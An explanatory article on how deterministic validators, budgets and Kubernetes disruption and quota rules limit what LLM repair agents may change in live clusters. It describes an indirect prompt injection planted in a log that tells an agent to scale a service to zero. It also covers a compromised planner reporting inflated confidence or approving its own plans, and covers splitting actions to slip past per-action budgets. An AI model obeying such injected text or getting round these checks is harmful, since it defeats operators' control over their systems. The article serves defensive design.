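# How deterministic validators limit what LLM agents may do to live Kubernetes systems

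## Kubernetes repairs, LLM agents and the checks between them

Kubernetes is open-source software that runs applications across a group of machines. It restarts programs that crash, spreads work over the machines and updates software to new versions. Many faults still need someone to make a further change, which engineers call a remediation. Engineers have begun to give part of this work to agents built on large language models (LLMs). An agent reads data about the running system, runs a command, checks the result and repeats these steps until the model's output marks the task as finished. A mistaken command can take a working service offline. One way to limit the damage is to let the agent propose repairs and have a gate, made of ordinary fixed code, check each proposal before anything changes.

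### A slow web service and four possible repairs

In *ARBITER*, Habibi and Leon-Garcia (2026) staged the kind of incident such agents face. They ran a model social network on a four-machine test cluster, with a web server that passes requests on to other services. They replaced the web server's software with a version that paused before answering. Fifteen seconds later, monitoring data showed that the slowest 1% of requests were taking at least 504 milliseconds, against a target of under 300.

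Kubernetes runs software on a cluster of machines called nodes (its *Glossary* has the official definitions of the terms used here). An image is a stored package of software. Running an image produces a container, and a pod, the smallest object in Kubernetes, holds one or more containers. Operators rarely start pods by hand. They write a Deployment, which states what image to run and how many identical copies (replicas) to keep, and a control loop moves the cluster towards that description. Changing the image in the Deployment starts a rollout, in which new pods replace old ones. Namespaces divide a cluster's objects into separate groups. All these changes pass through the API server, the front end of the software that manages the cluster, so what a person or program can change depends on the credentials it presents there.

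The 300-millisecond target is a service-level objective (SLO). *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter in Google's book on running large services, defines an SLO as a target value or range for something measured about a service. In this incident the measure was p99 latency, the time within which 99 of every 100 requests finish. Engineers prefer p99 to an average because averages hide the slowest requests. In Google's example, a typical request takes about 50 milliseconds but one in twenty takes 20 times as long, and an alarm based on the average would miss large changes during the day in how long the slow requests take.

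An engineer on call could try four repairs. Adding replicas helps when requests arrive faster than the existing pods can serve them. Raising the CPU limit helps a container that keeps hitting it. Evicting a pod so that a replacement starts on another node helps when other pods are competing for the same node's resources, though the replacement starts with an empty cache. None of these three fits the staged incident. New replicas would run the same slow image, extra CPU would not speed up a program that is waiting, and moving the pod would not help because the node was using less than 10% of its CPU. The record shows an image change 15 seconds earlier, so the right repair is the fourth, rolling back to the previous image.

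Kubernetes has an automatic response to load, the horizontal pod autoscaler (HPA), and it covers only the first of those options. As Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* explains, the HPA runs every 15 seconds by default, compares a metric such as average CPU use with a target, and computes

desired replicas = ⌈ current replicas × (current value ÷ target value) ⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Two replicas at 90% CPU with a target of 50% give 2 × 1.8 = 3.6, so the HPA asks for four. If the ratio is within 10% of 1, it leaves the number alone.

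Habibi and Leon-Garcia tested the HPA on two versions of the bad image, with five runs each and a ceiling of five replicas. One version used a lot of CPU, and the HPA scaled it to five copies every time. That kept throughput at the full 400 requests per second, though all five copies were faulty. The other version only waited, so CPU use stayed low, the HPA never acted, and the service handled about 183 of the 400 requests it received per second. An operator can feed the HPA other metrics, including latency, and it might then have reacted to the second version too, but it could still only have changed the number of copies.

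### What a language model adds, and what can go wrong

A fixed rule could have handled this incident by rolling back the image if latency exceeded its target soon after the change. But somebody has to foresee a case before writing a rule for it. In their survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) argue that language models suit operations work because much of the context is in tickets, manuals, commit messages and handover notes. Ordinary automation makes little use of such text.

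*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 90 problems in live clusters. The agents could query metrics, logs and traces (records of a request's path through the services), and typically ran 19 to 28 read-only commands before their first change. With models from early 2026, they fixed 40% to 79% of the problems, depending on the agent and model. They fixed 22% to 62% of the problems they had misdiagnosed, sometimes because a familiar remedy happened to work and sometimes because they saw the fault persist and tried again.

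It is less clear how much of this is a gain over rules. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) injected about sixty overlapping faults in an hour and scored each method out of 100 for linking alerts to faults, locating the causes and repairing them. A rule-based runbook with no language model scored 33.5. Only one of the 18 combinations of LLM method and model scored higher, at 41.3. It used a rule engine to group the alerts and called the model once per round. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults before the benchmark itself removed them. The conditions were harsh (110 seconds per turn, less than $8 per run), and stronger models with more time may well do better. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an agent beats a good runbook.

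The agents make several kinds of mistakes, and misdiagnosis may be the most common. In SREGym, they named the right cause in 38% to 73% of runs. Clark and colleagues saw every agent treat the first plausible anomaly as the fault, even when it was harmless noise that the benchmark had added. In several cases, an agent had already found evidence of the real cause and set it aside. When a node's disk returned intermittent read errors, the two agents whose runs the paper describes blamed the application's error handling, and neither checked the disk.

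An agent can also act on the wrong part of the system. Tian and colleagues measured the share of each agent's actions that targeted services the fault could not have affected. The share was zero for several agents, but for a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and tool calls, it was 35% with one model and 22% with another.

Habibi and Leon-Garcia found that when a record omitted the namespace, models sometimes invented one, writing "default" or "arbiter". This caused no harm because the component that makes the changes took the namespace from its own configuration. A command sent directly to the cluster would not have had this protection.

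The last kind of mistake requires an attacker. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes one who controls a program in a cluster and uses its log to tell any agent that reads it to free capacity by scaling the checkout service to zero. Language models do not reliably separate instructions from data, so the agent may obey. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Podala Narasimha reasons through the attack without running it, so the example shows how it could happen but not how often it would succeed.

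### Who holds the credentials

How much these mistakes matter depends on what the agent can do with its conclusions. There are three basic arrangements.

The agent can hold cluster credentials itself, as SREGym's agents do. They run kubectl, the Kubernetes command-line tool, and can try any repair it supports, which is useful when the fault is unusual. The best result for repairs, 78.5%, came from an agent that could undo a failed attempt and try another. But bad commands also go straight to the API server, and only the permissions attached to the credentials can stop them.

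At the other extreme, the agent only gathers evidence and suggests a repair, and a person decides whether to carry it out. Bilal and colleagues find the evidence comparatively strong for this kind of read-only help, and much less complete for systems that change configurations themselves. Waiting for a person's decision delays the repair when users are already seeing errors. Podala Narasimha also raises the problem of approval fatigue, in which a person who has approved a long run of sensible requests may stop reading them closely.

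In the arrangement in between, the agent proposes an action and a deterministic validator decides what happens to it. The planner, which may be an LLM or a set of rules, fills in a fixed form with an action from a closed list, a target and a few bounded numbers. The validator is code that always returns the same decision for the same proposal and cluster state. It allows the action, refuses it or sends it to a person. A separate executor holds the credentials and makes the change. ARBITER, the repair system Habibi and Leon-Garcia built, works this way. Podala Narasimha proposes a looser version for production clusters, in which reads and draft changes go ahead automatically, direct changes wait for a person's approval, and the API server refuses deletions outright.

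The case for the gate assumes that an attacker has taken complete control of what the model writes. Podala Narasimha argues that better training and prompts make this less likely but guarantee nothing, so every guarantee has to come from outside the model. A log line may lead a model to request zero replicas, but it has no effect on code that compares the requested number with a minimum. Engineers can also read and test that code like any other, and it stays the same when they replace the model behind the planner. The gate must be the agent's only way into the cluster, because an agent that keeps a working credential elsewhere can bypass it.

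A gate can test only the conditions someone has written into it. Podala Narasimha, who favours such controls, concedes that policy "cannot judge whether a permitted action is wise". Tian and colleagues' results suggest that this limit matters in practice. Their agents worked behind a policy layer that checked targets, confined changes to the benchmark's own resources and limited what an agent could do per turn. No agent attempted a forbidden operation, such as deleting the benchmark's namespace or reading protected secrets, but one still aimed 35% of its actions at the wrong services. On this evidence, an agent that nobody is attacking seldom attempts anything outrageous and is more likely to attempt a reasonable action on the wrong target.

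### Four cases of unsafe action

"Unsafe" therefore covers several kinds of failure, and a gate needs different information to catch each one. The table shows each kind in the slow web server example.

| Case | Example | Information needed to refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden in kind | Deleting the web server's namespace | A list of permitted actions and targets |
| Too large | Going from one replica to fifty | A cap on the size of each change |
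| Infeasible in the current state | Adding a replica when the namespace has no CPU quota left | The quota and its present use |
| Permitted but wrong | Adding one replica of the slow image | The reason the service is slow |

A gate can catch a forbidden type of action, or one that is too large, by reading the proposal and a settings file. To check whether an action is feasible, it has to query the live cluster. It looks up the quota and the disruption budget, a Kubernetes rule that limits how many of an application's pods an operator may deliberately take down at once. The result can be out of date by the time the change is made.

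Actions that are permitted but wrong are the hard case, because refusing them requires a correct diagnosis, which the planner may not have. Some of these actions only waste time. Tian and colleagues watched a coding agent deal with a bad image, where rollback was again the right repair. The agent identified the affected service, then made two configuration changes that did nothing and tried a third that the policy layer rejected. By the time it rolled back, the fault had two minutes left to run, too few for the repair to take effect. Under the same policy layer, another agent facing the same type of fault in a different application rolled back about three minutes after the fault began, and the service recovered.

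Other actions are admissible but harmful. Podala Narasimha gives the example of an agent that keeps restarting a service that is failing because of a downstream database. Each restart is allowed, but together they make the incident worse. A limit on repeated restarts would end the loop, but only after the first few had gone through.

Operators can add rules so that the gate blocks more wrong repairs. A gate with access to traces could, for example, refuse to add capacity to any service other than the one delaying requests. Each new rule also risks false blocks, which are refusals of safe repairs and can prolong an outage.

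The evidence on how validators perform comes from system designs, Kubernetes' rules, formal proofs, replays of recorded and hostile proposals, tests that inject faults into live clusters, timing experiments, and records of deployed products and real incidents.

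## From a proposed action to a bounded change

Habibi and Leon-Garcia's repair system, ARBITER, has two interchangeable planners, one that uses fixed rules and one that uses a language model. Both receive the same evidence and fill in the same form.

### What the planner receives

ARBITER collects traces, metrics and notices of changes from the cluster. It uses them to maintain a graph of which services call each other and which nodes they run on. The deployed version keeps at most ten minutes of data and 20,000 recorded operations.

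When a service misses its latency target, ARBITER extracts a short document from the graph. Its six fields cover the symptom, critical path, resource use, pod placement across nodes, recent changes and permitted actions. For the slow web server, the document showed the latency breach, the recent image change and a pod using about half a CPU.

The critical path is the chain of calls that determined how long a request took. ARBITER works it out from the slowest request of the last 60 seconds. If a web server spends most of that request waiting for another service, the path leads to the other service, and repairing the web server would probably help little. The document for the slow image had no critical path.

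No field carries raw log lines, so the log-based prompt injection that Podala Narasimha describes has no obvious way to reach the model. Some text from the cluster still does, such as the names of services and images. The short format also restricts diagnosis because a model that receives only this document, unlike the agents in SREGym, cannot open a log or try a test query. Habibi and Leon-Garcia accept that program errors, corrupted data and failures of outside services may still need a developer.

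The rule-based planner goes through the evidence in a fixed order. If the image of the slow Deployment changed within the last 240 seconds, it proposes returning to the old image. If the critical path leads to another service, it aims the repair there. When neither rule settles the matter, it ranks the remaining options by

score = confidence − 0.2 × cost

where the cost is the total change the action asks for. The language model gets one prompt and returns one proposal.

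### One form and four actions

A proposal is a small structured text with nine fields. The planner fills in the type of action, the target, the scope of the change and a safety budget, which states how much capacity the action would add or how many pods it would evict. The planner also gives the conditions that must hold beforehand, the effect it expects, its confidence, how long to observe the result and what should trigger an undo. No field accepts a shell command or a free-form Kubernetes patch, so the planner cannot express most of what kubectl can do.

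| Action | Cap per action | What changes | Automatic undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a replica | 1 replica | The Deployment's replica count | If pods stop being ready |
| Raise CPU | 0.1 CPU | The CPU setting in the pod template | If pods stop being ready |
| Evict a pod | 1 eviction | One pod, through the eviction interface | None |
| Roll back an image | No added capacity | The image in the pod template | None |

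The caps don't reliably indicate how many pods an action disturbs. Kubernetes' *Deployments* explains that any change to a Deployment's pod template, the part that describes its pods, starts a rollout. Raising the CPU or rolling back the image edits the template and so replaces every pod in the Deployment, while adding a replica leaves the existing pods in place.

The 0.1 CPU increase can add up to a large change because ARBITER applies it to every container. For a service with 40 single-container pods, one permitted action adds 4 CPUs in total and replaces all 40 pods. Kubernetes replaces them gradually, by default keeping at least 75% of the desired pods running and creating no more than 25% extra.

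For a rollback, the executor takes the earlier image from ARBITER's record of recent changes. If the action accepted any image name, a compromised planner could run arbitrary software. After a rollback, the latest entry in the record is the change from the bad image to the good one, so code that simply reversed that entry would bring the bad image back. Habibi and Leon-Garcia made the executor check the direction of each change to prevent this. They also restarted the controller between test runs to clear old entries.

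### The checks

The validator first rejects any text that does not parse or that lacks a required field. It then checks the action against an allow-list, so an invented action such as "delete_namespace" fails regardless of what the other fields contain. It also compares the target with a deny-list, where operators name the parts of the cluster that ARBITER must leave alone.

The validator then checks the proposal against a safety budget. Operators set limits on added replicas, added CPU, added memory and evictions, and the validator refuses a proposal that exceeds any of them. None of the four actions changes memory, so the memory limit has no effect yet.

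The last of these checks compares the planner's confidence with a threshold. The validator sends a proposal below the threshold to a person and can allow one above it automatically. The default threshold is 0.85, a cautious setting that Habibi and Leon-Garcia did not tune on their test workloads, and the deployed controller uses 0.95.

This is the weakest of the checks, because the planner supplies the number that determines how closely its own proposal is examined. An attacker who controls the model can make it report 0.99 for any proposal. In the published experiments the threshold had no effect, since every plan required approval. If an operator switched on automatic execution, the threshold would determine which actions run without human review. Operators could avoid the problem by basing that decision on facts the planner does not supply, such as the type of action and the importance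 of the service.

So far the validator has needed only the proposal and its settings. ARBITER runs the feasibility checks just before execution, since conditions may have changed while a plan waited for approval. They cover four things:

- **Quota.** For an action that adds replicas or CPU, the namespace must have enough quota left. In Kubernetes' *Resource Quotas*, a quota is a limit on the total resources a namespace consumes, set by an administrator.
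- **Disruption budget.** An eviction must be one that the application's disruption budget allows. In the live tests ARBITER also waited for a spare pod to be ready.
- **Concurrency.** The number of repairs already in progress must be below a cap.
- **Maintenance window.** If operators have restricted repairs to certain hours, the current time must fall within them.

The quota check has a small gap because it covers only actions that add capacity, and a rollback isn't counted as one. But a rollback normally starts a new pod before it removes an old one, so it temporarily needs spare capacity. In a namespace that has used up its quota, a rollback could pass the gate and then stall.

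### Approval, execution and undo

ARBITER stores each proposal as a remediation plan, an object in the Kubernetes API. The plan holds the action, the evidence, the approval status, the saved earlier state and the observed effect, so an engineer can reconstruct what happened and why.

Every plan in the experiments required approval, but no engineer read the plans. To make the runs repeatable, the test script approved every plan that passed the validator. The results therefore show what the code lets through, but not whether a person would have stopped a bad plan.

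Storing the approval in the plan also means that whoever sets up the permissions has to separate submitting a plan from approving it. The planner's side needs credentials to submit plans. If those credentials could also edit the approval status, a compromised planner could approve its own plans.

Once a plan is approved and passes the feasibility checks, the executor saves the current replica count or CPU setting if the action will change it. It then changes only the declared target. For replica and CPU changes, a rollback monitor checks whether the pods are ready. If readiness deteriorates beyond a grace period during the observation window, the monitor restores the saved values.

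### A check on the target

The checks described so far would accept a small repair to the wrong service. ARBITER has one check against this, which Habibi and Leon-Garcia call a semantic guard. They tested it on a fault in which users saw delays at the web server, but the cause was CPU pressure on the node running home-timeline, a service behind the web server. If a language model responds to such evidence by proposing more replicas or CPU for the web server, the guard blocks the change, but it allows the same action on home-timeline.

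The guard applies when the critical path contains a downstream Deployment that has a duration above zero and is not the one that missed its target. It does not check whether more CPU is the right remedy for that service, and it does not check evictions or rollbacks. It would not have helped with the slow image, because the evidence had no critical path and a pointless extra replica of the web server would therefore have passed.

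The guard could also block the correct repair when the web server itself is short of CPU. Most web servers call other services, and even a call of a few milliseconds has a duration above zero, so the rule as written could still apply. Requiring the downstream service to account for, say, half of the request's duration would reduce this risk, but the guard would then miss some wrong targets. Habibi and Leon-Garcia's live test used a fault where the downstream service was the right target, so it gives no estimate of how often the guard would block a good repair.

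Another weakness is that the guard runs in the separate program that calls the language model, before that program submits a plan. The rule-based planner does not need the guard, because its rules already follow the critical path. But any other program with permission to submit plans would bypass the guard, though the allow-list and the budget would still apply. Operators who want to rely on the guard would do better to move it into the controller.

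### Two proposals

In the slow web server incident, the right proposal is to roll back the image. Suppose the planner names the web server's Deployment, asks for no extra capacity and gives a confidence of 0.97. The form is complete, the action is on the allow-list and the target is not on the deny-list. The proposal requests zero under each of the budget's four limits. Its confidence would pass even the stricter threshold, but the controller still requires approval.

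After approval, ARBITER checks the maintenance window and the number of repairs in progress. The quota and disruption budget checks do not apply. The executor finds the old image in the record of changes and writes it into the pod template, and Kubernetes replaces the slow pods. No monitor checks whether latency then returns to normal. If latency still misses its target, the control loop will detect a breach and start again with new evidence.

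Suppose the planner requests three more replicas, as it did in one of the 78 model replies that Habibi and Leon-Garcia recorded. The request has a valid form, a permitted action and an acceptable target, but it exceeds the limit of one additional replica, so the validator denies it. ARBITER records the refusal and makes no change. It does not reduce the request to one replica or offer the plan to a person for approval.

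With the slow image, this refusal does no harm. If traffic had suddenly tripled, three replicas might have been right, and the refusal would be a false block. The planner could still get all three by requesting one at a time, with a separate approval for each. The HPA reacts much faster. By default, it can add four pods or double the number of pods, whichever is more, every 15 seconds.

### How far the three guarantees hold

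Habibi and Leon-Garcia claim three guarantees for this design: action validity, bounded blast radius and reversibility.

Action validity means that every change has passed the type check and the validator. The design guarantees this if the executor is the only route to the cluster. But validity concerns only the form of the action, so adding a replica of a faulty image is still a valid action.

The blast radius of a change is the extent of the damage it can do. ARBITER enforces its budget whatever the planner writes, so no single action can request more than the permitted capacity. This is narrower than a limit on damage, since the CPU increase that replaced 40 pods was within budget, and a rollback replaces every pod but counts as zero against the budget. The budget also treats all services alike, so an evicted pod counts the same whether it resized images in the background or held the cache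 that every customer request depends on.

Reversibility is the weakest of the three. Habibi and Leon-Garcia state that only adding replicas and raising CPU have rollback monitors, and that the other two actions rely on the validator and on approval. An eviction cannot be fully reversed, because Kubernetes starts a replacement but the old pod's cache and unfinished work are gone. An image rollback could be reversed by putting the newer image back, but ARBITER does not monitor for reasons to do so. One reason might be that the newer version changed the format of stored data, so the older version can no longer read it. The rollback would not repair that, because it restores only the pod template, according to the Kubernetes documentation.

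Even where a monitor exists, it checks readiness. Kubernetes' *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes* describes a probe as a periodic test that runs code in a container or sends it a network request. Kubernetes can stop sending traffic to containers that are not ready, but a slow container can pass such a test. If ARBITER had added a replica of the slow image, the new pod would probably have become ready, and ARBITER would have recorded a success while users kept waiting.

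Actions that make matters worse can go unnoticed for the same reason. Suppose a database is close to its connection limit, and each new replica opens twenty more connections. Every pod may stay ready while requests get slower. A monitor that compared latency before and after the action would be more likely to catch this, and ARBITER already measures latency to detect the fault. But latency also rises with traffic, so such a monitor would sometimes undo a good repair. Habibi and Leon-Garcia leave checks on overall metrics to later versions.

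Undoing a change also changes the live system. Restoring an old CPU setting edits the pod template again, which replaces every pod a second time. Restoring a replica count can conflict with the HPA, which manages the same number. If the HPA had raised a service from three replicas to eight during the observation window, writing back a saved value of three would remove capacity the service needed. Subtracting the one replica ARBITER had added would be safer.

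### Ten permitted actions

The budget applies to each action separately, so a planner that cannot add ten replicas at once can propose one replica ten times, and each proposal will pass the same check. This can happen without an attacker. For example, a new image might leak memory and begin to miss its latency target an hour after release. The rule for bad images looks back only 240 seconds, so the rule-based planner would turn to its other options. If it added a replica and the target was still missed, it would have the same reason to add another. Completing an action can also trigger a new round.

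Habibi and Leon-Garcia describe no limit on the total change over time. Their control algorithm keeps a history of past actions but passes it to the scorer that ranks the options. The validator receives only the proposal, the policy and the current state of the cluster. Its limits on replicas, CPU and memory apply to the size of each change, so it has no absolute cap, such as a maximum of eight replicas per service.

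Several other parts of ARBITER slow the accumulation or may stop it. The control loop has a rate limit, and the concurrency cap prevents ten repairs from running at once, though not from running one after another. A namespace quota limits the total if an administrator has set one, but it covers everything in the namespace, so a faulty service could use it all up and leave none for the other services. The disruption budget prevents too many simultaneous evictions, but it may allow the next one once a replacement pod is ready. The remaining safeguard is the person who approves the plans, who would need to notice that ten requests, each reasonable on its own, had come within an hour.

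Older Kubernetes tools already have the kind of limit that ARBITER lacks. The HPA has a maximum number of replicas, and operators can also cap how many it adds or removes within a period of up to half an hour. For the descheduler, a tool that evicts pods so that Kubernetes can place them better, operators can limit the total evictions from each node and each namespace across all its strategies. ARBITER could adopt either idea with little extra code, since it already stores every plan it executes.

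A simple counter works less well when several agents share a system. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated fifty purchasing agents, each with a $50,000 limit per order and a limit on how often it could order. Their company could tolerate $250,000 of possible loss in a day. When the price of supplies jumped, all the agents had the same reason to buy. Every order passed its own checks, but the possible loss exceeded the company's tolerance in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times that amount. The separate checks were enough with ten agents, but with a thousand the possible loss reached 48 times the tolerance.

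Mohammadi's remedy is a shared ledger. Before an action runs, trusted code estimates the loss that would remain after any recovery attempt. It then either reserves that amount or, if the total would exceed the budget, refuses the action. In the same simulation, the ledger kept every run within budget. When an attacker split a $1.5 million transfer into many small ones, checks on single actions let the full amount through, while the ledger stopped it at $459,000 however finely the attacker divided it.

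These were simulated purchases with known prices, so the figures do not carry over to a cluster, but the mechanism does, because an outage also prompts many agents to act at once. If a database slows down, a dozen services miss their targets together, and each service's planner may propose a replica that opens more connections to that database. Mohammadi also found evidence of shared behaviour in records of real agents. When agents working on different tasks encountered the same planted instruction, on average 84% of them carried out the same external action. A single hostile message read by several repair agents could have a similar effect.

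The simulation also included a circuit breaker, which halts all the agents once the observed loss reaches the limit. With no delay in observing losses, the final loss was just over the limit, at 1.03 times. With a delay of fifty time steps, it was 2.2 times the limit. ARBITER's rollback monitor has the same weakness, because it can respond only after an action has taken effect.

A cumulative limit also blocks some legitimate actions. Mohammadi's ledger allowed all the routine purchases before the price jump but only 14% of those in the burst. Once the budget was spent, ordinary purchases had to wait until it refilled. In a cluster, a run of useless repairs early in an outage could use up the allowance before anyone finds the right one. An attacker could also exhaust it on purpose. In the simulation, it helped to give each group of agents its own allowance and to let an authority approve a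 few exceptions, which the ledger recorded separately.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes a budget for temporary extra permissions that refills steadily and makes repeated requests more expensive. All agents that descend from the same owner's credentials share it, so an agent cannot obtain a new allowance by starting a helper. The cost of a request is multiplied by

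h = 1 + λ Σ 2^(−age ÷ T)

where the sum runs over all earlier requests, including refused ones, "age" is the time since each request, T is the time in which its effect halves, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1 and T = 10 minutes, requests made 10 and 20 minutes ago give h = 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75. When the budget cannot cover a request that is otherwise permitted, the owner decides.

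Applied to repairs, this would let an agent make one or two attempts with little penalty and bring in a person when it began to repeat itself. In the three-replica example, a planner can currently ask for three, be refused and then ask for one at a time without penalty. If refused requests also counted, the refusal would raise the penalty for the later requests.

Another approach, proposed by Bilal and colleagues, is to make the agent halt, hand over to a person or roll back when it exhausts a budget, fails a gate, lacks required evidence or keeps finding contradictory observations. ARBITER's loop instead records a denial and continues. A rule that handed the incident to an engineer after, say, two repairs with no improvement in latency would have ended the series of extra replicas at two. The rule would need only the latency that ARBITER already measures, not an estimate of what each action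 costs.

Any running total does need such an estimate, and ARBITER's current units would be a poor basis for one. In Mohammadi's simulation, underestimating budget use by half led to overspending in 32% of runs, with no warning from the ledger. ARBITER counts an image rollback as zero because it adds no capacity. If the total were kept in those units, a planner could roll a service back and forth all day, replacing every pod each time, without using any of its budget. Counting the pods that each action replaces would prevent this, but it would also make a rollback, the right repair for the slow web server, one of the listed actions that use the most budget.

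## What Kubernetes itself enforces

ARBITER's quota and disruption budget checks look up limits that Kubernetes also enforces. When a request reaches the API server, the server identifies the sender, checks that the sender has permission for the operation, and then runs admission control, a series of checks on the content of the request. It stores the change only if the request passes these checks, so it can still refuse a repair that the validator allowed. If the request is to evict a pod, the server also checks it against the application's disruption budget.

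### How many pods may be evicted

The team that runs an application usually writes its disruption budget. The budget selects a group of pods and states either how many must stay available (minAvailable) or how many may be unavailable (maxUnavailable). Kubernetes then keeps a count:

disruptions allowed = healthy pods − required healthy pods

The count never goes below zero. Kubernetes' *Specifying a Disruption Budget for your Application* defines a healthy pod as one whose status is Ready, so a pod running the slow image from the web server incident would probably count as healthy.

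If a PodDisruptionBudget requires two healthy pods and three are running, it allows 3 − 2 = 1 eviction. It then allows no more until the replacement is ready. If one of the three pods is already failing, the budget allows 2 − 2 = 0 evictions. Suppose one web server pod is crashing and a second is slow because other programs are overloading its node. Moving the second pod would fix the slowness, but the budget blocks the move. The refusal is reasonable because the eviction would leave one healthy pod to take all the traffic until a replacement started.

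The crashing pod is easier to remove. By default, Kubernetes lets a failing pod be evicted as long as the healthy ones still meet the requirement. Here two are healthy and two are required, so the eviction succeeds even though the count of allowed disruptions is zero. A validator that refused every eviction when that count was zero would wrongly block this one.

If two of the three pods were failing, the default policy would protect both from eviction to give them the best chance of recovering. A team can instead choose the AlwaysAllow policy, which lets failing pods be evicted regardless of the budget. Kubernetes' *Disruptions* recommends this setting because a program that keeps crashing can otherwise hold up maintenance on its node. But an eviction may then remove a pod that only needed more time to start.

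Adding a spare pod before evicting another, as ARBITER did in its live tests, can also get round a refusal, depending on how the team wrote the budget. If a fourth pod is added to the same three pods with one failing, and it becomes ready, three pods are healthy. A budget with a minAvailable of 2 then allows 3 − 2 = 1 eviction, so the eviction can proceed. With a maxUnavailable of 1, the number of healthy pods required rises with the number of replicas, from two to three, so the budget still allows 3 − 3 = 0 evictions. Kubernetes recommends maxUnavailable because it adjusts to the number of replicas, so adding a spare may often not help a repair agent.

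Teams can also write minAvailable or maxUnavailable as a percentage, and Kubernetes rounds both up to a whole number of pods. For seven pods, a minAvailable of 50% comes to 3.5, so four pods must stay available and three may be evicted. Rounding up is cautious for minAvailable, but for maxUnavailable it permits more disruption than the team asked for. A maxUnavailable of 30% comes to 2.1, so three of the seven pods, or 43%, may be unavailable.

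The effect is largest for a service with a single pod. A maxUnavailable or minAvailable of 30% rounds up to one, so the first setting lets Kubernetes evict the only pod, while the second prevents Kubernetes from evicting it while it is healthy. The owner usually wants Kubernetes to start a second pod before removing the first, which neither setting provides. Kubernetes' *KEP-4563* (2024), a proposal to improve evictions, lists this among the known problems with budgets. Services that an autoscaler shrinks to one pod in quiet periods have the same problem. The proposal also reports that some administrators ignore the budgets when they can't finish maintenance.

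### The API server has the last word on evictions

A program evicts a pod by sending a request to the Eviction API, the part of the API server that checks the pod's disruption budget. Kubernetes' *API-initiated Eviction* lists three possible responses. Code 200 means the server has allowed the eviction and is deleting the pod. Code 429 means the budget does not currently allow the eviction, though the server also sends this code when it is receiving too many requests. Code 500 points to a configuration error, such as two budgets covering the same pod. If no budget covers the pod, the budget check always passes.

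A validator that reads the count beforehand can only predict whether the API server will accept the request. The server uses the count at the time the request arrives, which another eviction or a failing pod may have changed since the check. The early check is still useful because it saves a person from approving a plan that would fail. But the executor may be refused even after a successful check, and it should then wait or hand the incident over.

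An executor should not respond to a refused eviction by deleting the pod directly, because deletion skips the budget. For evictions that stay stuck, Kubernetes' own advice is either to pause the automation and investigate or to wait and then delete the pod. An engineer may have good reason to choose deletion, but an executor that did so after every refusal would make the budget pointless. Kubernetes has separate permissions for evicting and deleting pods, so operators can prevent this by giving the executor only the first, which is all it needs.

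The API server can permit an eviction even when no node has room for the replacement pod. The documentation describes a three-node cluster in which an administrator drains one node for maintenance and then starts on a second. The budget permits the next eviction because enough pods are healthy, but the remaining node has no room for the replacement. The service runs two pods instead of three until someone adds a node. Kubernetes does not reserve space before an eviction, so a gate that must ensure a replacement has to wait until a spare pod is running before it allows the eviction.

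KEP-4563 would add a slower procedure called EvictionRequest, which lets an application take steps such as moving its data or starting another pod before the old one goes. If the application has no such procedure, Kubernetes falls back on the existing Eviction API and its budget. The proposal warns that permission to create these requests amounts to permission to delete pods, because the application's code may respond by deleting a pod that its budget protects.

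### Changes that the budget does not limit

A disruption budget limits evictions, and pods go down in many other ways.

| How a pod goes down | Does the budget limit it? | What does |
|---|---|---|
| Eviction through the API | Yes | The budget |
| Direct deletion of the pod or its Deployment | No | Permission to delete |
| Scaling down | No | Permission to scale, and any admission policy |
| Rollout after a change to the pod template | No | The Deployment's rollout settings |
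| An eviction mark (a "NoExecute taint") on the node | No | Permission to edit nodes |
| Node failure | No | Nothing, though spare replicas soften the effect |

Node failures and rollouts still count against the budget. If a node failure takes down one of three pods, the budget cannot prevent that loss, but it will block the next eviction.

An operator can taint a node to force out pods that do not tolerate the taint, although this does not look like an eviction. Kubernetes deletes those pods directly, without using the Eviction API, according to the engineering blog ahmet.im. An agent with permission to edit nodes could therefore empty a node this way even without permission to delete pods.

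ARBITER's rollback monitor undoes an added replica by scaling down. The budget does not apply to scaling down, and the executor does not choose which pod is removed. According to KEP-4563, Kubernetes chooses based on the pods' age, how they are spread across the nodes and an optional "deletion cost" that the owner can set. It may remove a pod other than the one ARBITER added, and may leave the remaining pods unevenly spread.

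The most important gap for repair agents is that PodDisruptionBudgets don't limit rollouts. ARBITER's CPU increase edits the pod template, which triggers a rollout that replaces every pod without calling the Eviction API, so even a budget that forbids all evictions has no effect. A planner that the budget stops from moving a pod could still replace every pod by requesting another 0.1 CPU.

The Deployment's own rollout settings control how fast this happens. One, also called maxUnavailable, limits how many pods may be missing during the rollout. The other, maxSurge, limits how many extra pods Kubernetes may create. Both default to 25%. Kubernetes rounds a Deployment's maxUnavailable down but a budget's maxUnavailable up. For three pods, 25% is 0.75, so the Deployment keeps all three running, while a budget with the same percentage would allow one to be missing.

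These defaults make most rollouts gentle, but an owner can choose others. Under the Recreate strategy, Kubernetes terminates all the old pods before it adds new ones, according to the monitoring company Blue Matador. A small CPU increase would then take the whole service down until the new pods start. A gate could catch this by checking the strategy before it allows any change to the template. ARBITER's published checks do not include this test.

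Newer versions of Kubernetes can avoid the rollout. Network World's *Kubernetes 1.35 enables zero-downtime resource scaling for production cloud workloads* (2025) reports that, since version 1.35, administrators can change the CPU of a running pod without recreating it. An executor could use this to give one overloaded pod more CPU without changing the others. The template would keep the old value, however, so a replacement pod would start with it.

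### Quotas take effect later than the repair

Kubernetes enforces a namespace's quota through admission control. When someone tries to create a pod, the API server adds the pod's requested CPU to the amount already in use and refuses the pod if the total would exceed the limit.

ARBITER adds a replica by changing a number in the Deployment, which does not itself create a pod. Suppose the quota is 10 CPUs, 9.7 are in use and each web server pod requests 0.5. The API server accepts a change from two replicas to three. Kubernetes' control loop then tries to create the third pod, but the quota blocks it because usage would rise to 10.2 CPUs. The Deployment now specifies three replicas but has only two. The loop keeps trying, so the third pod may appear hours later, when another team frees some CPU and the incident is long over.

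An early check is therefore more useful for quotas than for disruption budgets. Kubernetes immediately refuses an eviction that would violate a disruption budget, but it accepts a request for replicas that would exceed a quota, and the failure occurs later in another part of the system. Without its own quota check, an executor could record a success for a repair that never happened.

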